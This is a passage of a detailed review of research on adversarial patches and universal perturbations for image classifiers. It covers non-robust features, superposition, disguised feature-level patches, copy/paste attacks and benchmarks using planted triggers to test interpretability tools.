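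Probably nobody tampered with the networks in the patch experiments, so a test on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues visualized its classes and compared the activity these visualizations cause in each layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a visualization was about as similar to the activity from photographs of its class as the activity from photographs of unrelated classes was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

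This objection applies fully to patches, because an optimized patch could also produce the target class through unusual processing in the network. The hen with a toaster patch doesn't answer the objection. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier matched it to real toasters by comparing features from the end of ResNet-50, where we would expect a patch and a toaster to have similar features even if the network had processed them differently in earlier layers. Repeating the layer-by-layer comparison with patches and equally small photographs of toasters would show at which layer the processing becomes similar.

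Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's response to other images can be predicted from the images that give its highest and lowest activity, even when those two values are known. For any prediction rule based on this information, there is a network that fits the information but for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range between the two values. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller largest error than always guessing the midpoint. This means that a high score for one image guarantees nothing about similar images. For example, a patch that reliably produces "toaster" doesn't establish that chrome or slots would do so on their own. The theorem covers every possible network, including very strange ones, so visualizations of real networks may still be informative.

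They recommend using visualizations to come up with hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. For example, Carter and colleagues' visualization only suggested that noodles mattered, and they used pasted photographs to test it.

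## Universal perturbations and non-robust features

A patch that shows a recognizable image might still work mainly through patterns people can't interpret. The most detailed evidence comes from universal adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that cover the whole picture and change a network's answer on most photographs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced them a year before the toaster patch.

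Like the search for a universal patch, the search for a universal perturbation averages over many photographs. But a perturbation is added to the photograph at low strength, whereas a patch replaces the pixels it covers. None of the experiments in this section used patches, so any conclusions about patches drawn from them are inferences.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture is. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and f is scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

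- A feature is **useful** if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, which means that it goes with the correct label on average.
- It is **robustly useful** if E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. Here Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to the picture, and "inf" picks the most harmful one. The feature must still go with the label after that change.
- It is **non-robust** if it is useful but the second average is below γ for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then reverse its link to the label.

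Suppose that each of a picture's 10,000 pixels tends to be slightly brighter in cat photographs than in dog photographs, by 0.02 of its standard deviation, and that the pixels otherwise vary independently. A single pixel barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the small differences add up, and a classifier that uses only the total brightness is right about 84% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel of the cat photographs by 0.02 standard deviations, and brightens every pixel of the dog photographs by the same amount, reduces that to about 16%. In the formulas, the first average is about 0.7 and the second is about −0.7. The same attack would barely change a large, dark stripe.

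Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so a network has no reason to prefer stripes to total brightness.

### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled. For example, they added a faint perturbation to a photograph of a dog that made an existing network classify it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

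In one version, the new labels were random, so the visible objects had almost nothing to do with them. In another, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one. If the rule relabels every dog as "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will classify dogs in the test set as cats and score badly.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
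|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new networks recognized real cats after training on pictures labelled "cat" in which people see no cats. The perturbations must have contained features that are also associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

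This may also explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

### Recognizable regions

Ordinary perturbations, fitted to one photograph, look like noise even when magnified. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared them with universal perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They mainly used a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten super-classes, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck", each made up of six ImageNet classes. If a perturbation at their usual strength limit were spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, it would change each colour value by about 4 steps out of 255.

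In the magnified universal perturbations, Park and colleagues saw what looked like dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms, an insect, and the outlines of cars and trucks. To test whether those parts mattered to the network, they cut 64 random regions of 80 by 80 pixels out of each perturbation, added each region separately to test photographs, and measured its attack success rate. Where the regions varied widely in strength, they first scaled them all up to match the strongest. The regions with the highest success rates were also the most recognizable.

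The judgement of what was recognizable came from the researchers, who knew the target classes, but the success rates came from the network.

Using perturbations limited pixel by pixel, Park and colleagues tried blanking out the least effective regions or replacing them with copies of the most effective ones. The perturbation worked best with its original regions in place, so the unrecognizable regions evidently help when combined with the rest, even though they achieve little alone.

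In a related experiment, Park and colleagues trained a network on all 60 of the original classes and made universal perturbations for six kinds of bird. The imagery was more specific, and they could see the outline of a chicken in one perturbation and the neck of an ostrich in another. When a network is trained to tell birds apart, its perturbations apparently show the parts that distinguish them.

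### Moving the pattern

Park and colleagues also shifted perturbations aimed at "bird" across the picture, wrapping them around at the edges. They tested ordinary perturbations on the 256 photographs they were made for, and universal ones on all 256. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the ordinary perturbations produced "bird" only 10% of the time, which is chance, while the universal ones kept some of their effect.

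Patches are trained at random positions, so we'd expect them to survive being moved. Park and colleagues never shifted anything during the search, but they give a short argument for why universality alone should produce this result:

1. A universal perturbation works on most photographs, including a photograph that has been shifted to the left.
2. A network gives roughly the same answer if the whole picture, perturbation included, is shifted back to the right.
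3. The photograph is now in its original position and the perturbation has moved to the right, so the moved perturbation also works.

The same reasoning applies to any other change that leaves photographs looking like photographs and barely affects the network's answers.

### Easier to read, harder to learn from

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues and found that networks learned less about the target classes from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones, even though universal perturbations may look more like those classes. A network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on normal photographs, while one trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. With a pixel-by-pixel limit on perturbation strength, the figures were 78.7% and 26.5%. On CIFAR-10 they were 64.3% and 23.3%.

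Universal perturbations fail on some photographs, so Park and colleagues used only the successful cases and reduced the comparison set to the same size. They also found that universal perturbations transferred much less well to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16.

They then varied the number of photographs used to make each perturbation:

| Photographs per perturbation | Accuracy of the new network | Percentage points above guessing |
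|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

The last figure is below 23.2% because Park and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings for this comparison, whereas 23.2% is the best result from several sets. Recognizable imagery became obvious only with about 64 or more photographs.

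The test measures how much a new network can learn about real birds from a whole collection of patterns. It doesn't measure how strongly a pattern affects the original network, or whether the pattern has anything to do with birds. This explains much of the apparent paradox that a network learns less from the patterns that people can read.

An ordinary perturbation can use any faint cue that works on its photograph, perhaps a feather-like texture on one and a slight change of colour on another. Thousands of them provide a broad sample of the cues associated with birds. A universal perturbation has to work on all of the photographs, and few cues do. Park and colleagues noticed that universal perturbations for the same target look alike even when the search starts from a different point, and that adding more of them to the training set raised accuracy only marginally. A new network trained on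 them could learn to spot the same faint bird's head without learning much else about birds.

The table also suggests that something other than the readable imagery displaces the useful signal. Accuracy had already fallen to 21.8% at 32 photographs, before the imagery was obvious, and it fell by less than 3 more points between 32 and 256, while the imagery appeared. A perturbation made from 32 photographs therefore seems to contain little readable imagery and little useful signal.

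The early fall might happen because a perturbation made for two photographs has to divide its limited strength between them. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the strength of perturbations made for single photographs. The new network reached 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs at full strength, so dividing the strength can't explain the loss. Using more similar photographs didn't help much either. Universal perturbations made from a single ImageNet class, such as a breed of terrier, gave 27.1%.

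### A bird's head can be non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Park and colleagues' results suggest that some of them are merely faint.

A robust network, one trained to withstand faint perturbations, didn't respond to amplified universal perturbations for "bird" at any strength tested, while ordinary networks responded more as the strength rose. Small regions cut out of a perturbation didn't affect the robust network either, and the regions most recognizable as birds had the largest effect on the ordinary one. As a control, a perturbation made against the robust network did fool it, so that network wasn't simply unresponsive.

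The faint head is therefore probably a non-robust feature, even though people can see it. The ordinary network may rely on a cue that real birds have but that affects pixel values so little that a faint pattern can reproduce it. Features that people can recognize aren't necessarily robust, so we can't tell from a patch's imagery whether the network is using a robust or a non-robust feature.

### Patterns that overpower the photograph

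Zhang and colleagues compared logits and found that a universal "sea lion" pattern dominates the photograph. They went further, concluding that universal perturbations are features and that photographs behave like noise to them. If so, the choice of photographs shouldn't matter much. They made perturbations for eight target classes using ImageNet and three other collections, one of them of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. On GoogLeNet, the average success rate was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the search seems to need backgrounds with some of the structure of photographs.

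They also tried a search that raises only the target's logit. On four of five networks, its success rate was within about 3 points of the rate for a search that also lowers the strongest rival's logit. This supports the view that a universal pattern can work by adding evidence for its target, without being optimized to suppress the alternatives.

But the evidence a perturbation adds for a class may have little effect on other networks. Zhang and colleagues could see sea-lion-like patterns in their perturbations, and one made for ResNet-152 caused that network to classify 70.2% of photographs as sea lions. With the same perturbation, four other networks did so on at most 1.63%. Across all five networks, much of the effect carried over only between VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related. Yang and colleagues' patches, made on VGG19 alone, did just as badly on other networks. If the visible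 sea-lion pattern were enough to cause the classification, it should have worked on more than one design. The classification must depend on details of the pattern that suit one network, or on a likeness too faint for the others to detect.

A pattern can also dominate a network's output when no target class is chosen. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) searches for a faint pattern that makes a network give the same output for the pattern alone as for the pattern added to any photograph. The resulting class was "common iguana" for VGG19, "sock" for VGG16 and "theater curtain" for ResNet-152. With the pattern added, VGG19 classified 92.93% of photographs as "common iguana". Through VGG19's layers, the representation of a patterned photograph gradually shifted from resembling that of the original to resembling that of the pattern. The paper describes the patterns as regular textures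 that would mean little to a person. Iguana skin, knitted wool and curtain folds are all repetitive, so perhaps the search favors classes that a network can recognize from a repeated texture.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came to a similar conclusion from geometry. They looked for the directions in image space along which a network's boundary between classes curves most sharply. Each direction is a pattern that one can add to or subtract from a picture. One such pattern for CIFAR-10 is a mild diamond striping, and adding it to a picture of a deer changes the network's answer to "frog". The pattern has nearly the same effect whatever the picture shows.

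The networks also rely on these same directions for much of their normal performance. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the photographs' components along a fairly small number of these directions, the networks often retained most of their accuracy. The flattest directions were nearly useless for classification. Attacks restricted to a set of directions could also be weakest when those directions preserved what people could recognize in the photographs.

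The diamond pattern doesn't look like a frog, and subtracting it raises the "frog" score about as well as adding it does. This would be unexpected for a picture of a frog, because its negative looks quite different. So a universal pattern can be tied to a class, and even to how a network recognizes that class, without containing any class imagery. Park and colleagues saw more class imagery, but mostly when they used larger photographs and searched directly for one target. Their CIFAR-10 perturbations for "bird" and "cat" sometimes failed, and the failed ones showed nothing recognizable.

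### Leaks and bugs

The relabelling test assumes that faint perturbations can't carry robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that they can, to a small degree. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After the pictures are randomly relabelled, the feature averages zero under both new labels. The attack slightly raises it in every picture newly labelled "cat" and lowers it in the rest. Each change is too small to alter how a person would label the picture, but a new network can learn from the small difference between the two groups.

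Goh trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 using only provably robust features. With random new labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares this with 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure in Ilyas and colleagues' table is 63.3%. With labels changed by a fixed rule, the classifier reached only 6.81%, so Goh found no leakage of robust features in that case. Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

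Leakage is a more serious worry for universal perturbations, because it could explain most of a result as low as 23.2%. When Park and colleagues repeated their test with a fixed rule and pixel-by-pixel limits, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. This is still clearly above chance, so a small amount of the signal is non-robust.

Some perturbations contain no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different starting points. They fooled the first network 99.3% of the time and a newly trained one 1.7% of the time, whereas ordinary perturbations fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. In the relabelling test, a network trained on images with these perturbations reached 2.8% accuracy, compared with 33.2% for ordinary perturbations, because it learned to associate the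 visible objects with their wrong labels.

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some labels deliberately wrong. A tiny perturbation could flip its answers, although a black square has no obvious non-robust features. The formal definition implies that every set of pictures has such features, which Nakkiran considers a flaw in the definition.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They said the results strengthen the link between whether adversarial examples transfer to other networks and whether networks can learn useful features from them. A patch made on a single network may still exploit that network's quirks, because averaging over photographs can't remove a quirk that appears on every photograph.

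*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another possible explanation for the result of the relabelling test, which is that the new network is copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the test works between different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. They accept that it copies features, but consider this a restatement of their own hypothesis.

### Small parts of real parts

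A dog's nose could contain both robust and non-robust features. Its overall shape is robust, but a fine pattern on its surface might be useful and easy to reverse. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call such features entangled and contrast them with features that respond to unrelated quirks of the photographs.

Researchers trained networks on perturbed, relabelled images, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only what a robust network extracts from the originals. A network that had learned only unrelated features should do no better than chance. On nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11.1%, the networks scored between 24.3% and 31.4%. When labels were assigned by a fixed rule to guard against leakage, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored only slightly above chance, between 11.1% and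 14.3%.

The rebuilding is approximate, and some non-robust cues may survive it, but the ImageNet results make it more plausible that the unreadable part of a pattern is often a fragment of something readable, such as a cat's whiskers, an example from Springer and colleagues. This explanation fits the gradual appearance of imagery in Park and colleagues' perturbations, and Menn and colleagues' finding that shapes emerge when many noisy patterns are averaged.

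### Features that share directions

Two more recent papers trace adversarial examples to how a network stores features. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If a network needs more features than that, some must overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_i · v_j)

where a_i is how active feature i is, v_i is its direction, with a length of one, and the sum is interference from the other features. In ordinary pictures few features are active, so the interference is small. But suppose that 200 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.05. Raising each of them by just 0.1 adds 1.0 to the toaster reading, though none of them has anything to do with toasters.

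Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network can store more features when they are rarely active together, so the researchers could control how much the features overlapped by changing the data. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack. Training networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap.

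In a real ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly, using a second network that breaks the layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage, about 126 features were active for ordinary photographs and about 351 for perturbed ones. One would expect this increase if attacks work through many small interferences, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the overlap in the ResNet and observe the effect.

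Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks on small networks by calculating the best perturbation from the overlaps between features. The calculated perturbation pointed in nearly the same direction as the one an attack found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the networks had enough room to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

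Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed a prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between class directions predicted. When the layer had two numbers for ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. An ImageNet ResNet-18 has about half as many numbers in this layer as classes, and at that ratio the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.59 on four datasets. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers for 1,000 classes, so a shortage of numbers alone wouldn't force its class directions to overlap. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they don't conclude that it is necessary.

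Neither paper tested universal patterns. Interference could well survive averaging over photographs, since the 200 small contributions in the example add up regardless of what else is in the picture. A patch that relied on them might look like a jumble of parts from unrelated objects, or like nothing recognizable. Its features would be connected to toasters only by where the network stores them, a third possibility besides toaster parts and cues that accompany toasters in photographs.

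### From faint patterns to patches

A patch covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. Ilyas and colleagues define robust features relative to Δ(x), the set of allowed changes, so allowing patches changes which features count as robust. For example, the presence of leopard spots is fairly robust to changing pixel values by 4 steps out of 255, but not to pasting in a square of leopard fur.

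A patch can use robust features, non-robust features or both, because it has enough contrast for a complete eye or beak. If a 42-by-42-pixel patch changes each colour value by half of its range, the total change is about six times the limit that Park and colleagues set, by their own measure, and all of it is in one place. Park and colleagues could say that their perturbations mainly used non-robust features because strong features are hard to create with faint changes, but that reason doesn't apply to patches.

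The cat and dog example shows how a patch could still use a non-robust feature. A patch over 2% of the picture covers 200 of the 10,000 pixels. Darkening them by 0.02 standard deviations barely changes the total brightness, but darkening them by one full standard deviation changes it as much as the faint attack on the whole picture does. People would plainly see the change, but only as a dark square. Real networks are much more complex, but the example shows why a clearly visible patch doesn't have to look like the class it triggers.

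Work on patches independently supports some of Park and colleagues' conclusions. Karmon and colleagues' noise for a single photograph also failed when moved, while their universal patches worked in other positions and often showed class imagery. Nobody seems to have made patches from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 photographs, so the threshold of about 64 may not apply to patches. Pintor and colleagues used only 20 photographs, but they also varied the patch's position and angle and used three networks. Such variation may partly make up for having few photographs, since Park and colleagues found that even altered copies of a single photograph produced some imagery, though less clearly.

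The finding that recognizable regions account for most of the perturbation's effect may also bear on patches, because an amplified 80-by-80 region is the closest thing to a patch in these experiments. It is still an overlay, though, and the photograph shows through it.

We don't know whether patches carry as little general information about their targets as universal perturbations do. Someone could test this by pasting thousands of different patches onto photographs, labelling each picture with its patch's target, and training a new network on them. The network would probably learn to classify the pictures by their patches and ignore the photographs, since patches are so conspicuous, but the test would still work. If the network could recognize real jaguars after learning the class only from "jaguar" patches, the patches must share some features with real jaguars.

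## Disguised patches and the shortcuts they reveal

Faint perturbations can change a network's answer with little or no imagery people recognize. A patch can show a bold picture of its target class, and one way to test whether it needs to is to penalize any resemblance to that class during the search. Casper and colleagues did this and looked at what the patches showed instead. They also pasted photographs of objects suggested by their patches into other pictures to see whether the network made the same mistakes.

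### Penalizing resemblance to the target

They made the patches with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. The software adjusts numbers inside the generator, which then draws the patch, so it never adjusts the pixels directly. Changes there tend to add or alter whole features, such as stripes or eyes, and Casper and colleagues call the results feature-level patches. In the notation used earlier, the software minimizes

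E[ −log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ] + λ₁ TV(p) + λ₂ F(p) + λ₃ H(p) + λ₄ log Q(ŷ | p)

The first term is Brown and colleagues' objective with its sign reversed. The λs set how much weight each of the other terms gets:

- TV(p) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise.
- F(p) is high when a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as generated. This term pushes the patch to look realistic.
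- H(p) measures how undecided a second classifier is about the patch on its own. It is 0 when that classifier is certain of one class and 6.9 when it spreads its answer evenly over 1,000 classes, so this term favours patches that look like something in particular.
- Q(ŷ | p) is the probability that the second classifier gives the target class when the patch fills the view. Lowering it pushes the patch away from the target.

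The second classifier is a robust network because Casper and colleagues found that this made the patches easier to interpret. The researchers chose the disguise in the tie-dye experiment, but here the search can produce a disguise resembling any class except the target.

### Seven versions of the method

Casper and colleagues compared the full method with six reduced versions. Three each left out one of the last three penalties, and a fourth left out all three. The fifth kept the penalties but adjusted pixels directly. The sixth also adjusted pixels directly but left out the three penalties, which makes it essentially the method of Brown and colleagues.

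For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until 250 had passed the disguise test, meaning that the network didn't assign the patch alone to its target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and measured the average probability the network gave the target class.

The pixel-level patches made without penalties were the least effective of the seven types, and they passed the disguise test less often than four of the others. Their weakness is odd, because a search over pixels can in principle produce every picture the generator can and many that it can't. The disguise test may have removed the strongest of them, if those were the ones that looked most like their targets. But patches made with the generator and no penalties went through the same test and did better, so the generator itself probably helps, perhaps by keeping the search close to patterns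 that networks learn from photographs.

Unlike the toaster patch, these pixel-level patches started as images made by the generator, and some still show faint traces of an object unrelated to the target. Anyone interpreting a patch therefore needs to know its starting point.

To test whether the disguised patches still work when printed, Casper and colleagues made 100 more with the full method, printed the ten that worked best on screen, and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana, a lemon and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, the network gave the target class an average probability of 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The results varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Because the ten patches were chosen as the best of 100, the results are also weak evidence of how well a typical disguised patch works.

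### The crane that might be a pufferfish

A disguised patch can still resemble its target. The patch that depicts a crane has some of the colouring of its target class, pufferfish. If that colouring makes the attack work, the patch does contain class imagery, though only of the pufferfish's skin and not the whole fish.

Casper and colleagues accept that the more a patch resembles its target, the less disguised it is, and arguably the less adversarial. They add that pufferfish features are much easier to find for someone who knows to look for them, as with experts' descriptions of the toaster patch. To measure realism, they used another network, Inception-v3, in place of people.

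The penalties can't rule out this kind of leak. The second classifier receives the patch at full size, where the crane is obvious, while the network under attack receives it shrunk into a corner. A patch could score well on both with a crane in the fine detail and a pufferfish in the broad colours. Applying the resemblance penalty to shrunken copies as well would fix this.

### From coloured balls to a traffic light

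A patch can show one thing and work because of another. Casper and colleagues therefore treated what they saw in a patch as a hypothesis and tested it with copy/paste attacks, in which someone pastes one natural image into another to cause an unexpected answer. Their best-known case went like this:

1. They optimized patches to make a ResNet-50 classify photographs of bees as flies. For this purpose, they left out the disguise penalties.
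2. They looked through the patches and saw round, brightly coloured balls.
3. They guessed that the network treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly, and chose a real object with that feature, a traffic light.
4. They pasted a picture of a traffic light into photographs of bees. For one photograph, the network went from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly".

Nobody had optimized the traffic light, so it couldn't contain hidden patterns tuned to the network's weights. If it causes the same mistake as the patch, an ordinary visible feature is enough to cause that mistake, and the researchers found that feature by interpreting the patch. This is a much stricter test of their interpretation than asking whether it sounds plausible.

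Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept, and its design makes successes easier to find. A person chose which motifs to pursue, and the researchers allowed themselves up to ten pasted images for each attack of this kind. If each image had a one in ten chance of working by luck, a set of ten would contain at least one success about 65% of the time. The researchers then displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target's probability rose most, so an image that worked on only 12% of the bee photographs would still provide six successes.

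Even if pasting in a traffic light worked reliably, the effect might come from its dark casing, or from covering part of the picture, rather than from the coloured lights. Pasting in a grey traffic light, or a plain dark box of the same size, would separate these possibilities.

Traffic lights presumably don't appear with flies in the training photographs, so this cue isn't a shortcut in the sense used here. My best guess is that one detector responds to both traffic lights and flies' eyes, which are large, round and often red. Carter and colleagues suspected that a shared detector also explained the confusion between baseball stitching and a shark's teeth.

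The patches also depended on their backgrounds, which were all images of bees. They are therefore universal only within that class, and they needed to supply only what separates a fly from a bee in the network's scoring. When Casper and colleagues made ordinary feature visualizations of "fly", which show what is typical of the class, they found little that looked like a traffic light. In another of their attacks, pasting a blue object into images of Indian elephants makes the network classify them as African elephants, but the visualizations of "African elephant" contained no extra blue.

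### Searching a quarter of a million pictures

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates the part of the search that a person had done. Its method, SNAFUE, first makes feature-level patches for a pair of classes, for example to make the network classify photographs of envelopes as "carton". It then runs the ten best patches and 265,457 candidate pictures through a ResNet-18 and records the feature vector that each produces just before the final scores.

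The software then picks the 300 candidates whose vectors are closest in direction to those of the patches. It skips any picture for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes. Finally, it pastes each candidate into 50 photographs of the source class, at random positions, and keeps the ten candidates that raise the target's probability most. Each pasted picture covers about 15% of the photograph.

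SNAFUE found working images for all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, including the three by Carter and colleagues. In most cases, these images had features similar to the ones people had found. The researchers left out a tenth attack, in which Casper and colleagues had tried to get traffic lights classified as flies, because the original examples hadn't worked.

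The researchers next ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confuses. Of the 50,000 pictures it selected, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the target class in at least half of the photographs. As a control, the researchers put crops from photographs of the target class through the same screening, and 10.4% succeeded. Pictures that the network didn't associate with the target when shown alone were about two thirds as likely to succeed as pieces of the target. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the software appears to have chosen and scored the pictures on the same 50 photographs.

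The results for unrelated classes were much weaker. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing register as ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". The generated patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did.

This gap matters for interpreting universal patches, which have to work on every kind of background. The natural pictures failed even though they matched the generated patches as closely as a large collection allowed. The patches may exaggerate visible features beyond anything in a photograph, like the gull's striped rod, or they may contain patterns that the matching missed. Copy/paste tests have confirmed interpretations of patches mainly where the classes were already close.

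### Shortcuts and lookalikes

Casper and colleagues attributed some of SNAFUE's discoveries to the training data and others to how the network represents images. In the first group, pasting a cat onto an envelope makes the network label the image "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle makes it label the image "tricycle". These are plausible shortcuts, since cats sit in boxes and children ride tricycles. In the second group, black-and-white birds shift the network's output towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab".

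The sorting rests on common sense, and counting the cats in ImageNet's carton photographs would give the first kind better support. Some results are also hard to interpret. SNAFUE chose pictures to make one breed of brown dog register as another, the vizsla. Different pictures shared different features, which were brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

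Other researchers have catalogued ImageNet shortcuts without using patches. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi studied five features that a robust network uses to predict each of 232 classes. They showed crowdworkers where each feature was active in photographs and asked whether it was part of the object or something separate. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the catalogue to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 features, 630 were separate from the object. These were spread across 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five features were separate from the object.

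Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the hummingbird feeders, also collected photographs for 100 classes that show the cue without the object, such as a jet of water without a fireboat. Several ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes as the robust network used to find the cues, so Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set more than any one network. Training on a larger version of ImageNet reduced the problem, though "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. The two catalogues overlap only partly. Both include the fireboat's water jet, but only Neuhaus and colleagues' includes cues for "freight car" and "koala".

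If a patch search draws on the same features, most patches should contain parts of the object, and a minority should contain something that merely accompanies it. In two less clear cases from Casper and colleagues, patches for "barbershop" show the stripes of a barber's pole, and patches for "bikini" show a particular type of skin. The stripes are a reasonable cue for the network to use, but relying on skin type is a harmful bias.

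The catalogues, however, describe cues in full-size photographs, and these cues may not work in a patch. A photograph of a toaster, for example, works at full size but fails as a patch. Pasting Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs into other images at patch size would show which cues still work at that size.

### Planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's shortcuts to check a patch against. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, the study that included the fork and the cicada, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting shortcuts themselves.

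The researchers retrained a ResNet-50 on altered data to give it 12 triggers of three types. Four were small pasted images, such as a smiley face. Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin. The last four were natural objects. For example, the researchers found training photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled some of them "cicada", which makes the fork by definition a shortcut to that label.

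The table gives the share of people who picked the right trigger from the eight options after seeing ten images from one method, averaged over the triggers of each type:

| Images shown | Pasted images | Natural objects | Styles | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level patches | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Feature-level patches | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Feature-level patches from a retrained generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
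| Natural pictures chosen by SNAFUE | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| Visualizations of the target class, drawn by a small network | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| Visualizations of inner neurons, drawn by a small network | 29% | 33% | 10% | 24% |
| TABOR, a method for finding planted triggers | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Visualizations of the target class, built from waves | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Visualizations of inner neurons, built from waves | 11% | 7% | 18% | 12% |
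| All nine sets together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Pixel-level patches were about as informative as feature-level ones for pasted images, but far less informative for natural objects. Their 25% score for natural objects comes almost entirely from one trigger, the fork, which 90% of people identified correctly. Only 1% identified the apple, 3% the sandwich and 6% the doughnut. These three scores are well below chance, so the patches must have led people towards the wrong options.

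One reason may be that a patch for "bucket" can show a bucket. The planted apple made the network output "bucket" only 38.7% of the time, so ordinary bucket features may have been an easier way to get a high score. Feature-level patches, at least in their fully disguised form, were penalized for looking like the target, which makes the search more likely to produce an apple.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports results that support this explanation. One team, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximizing a class's logit tended to hide planted triggers behind the stronger features the network had learned naturally. Yun's team modified a feature-level generator to penalize resemblance to the target and beat the previous best score of 49%.

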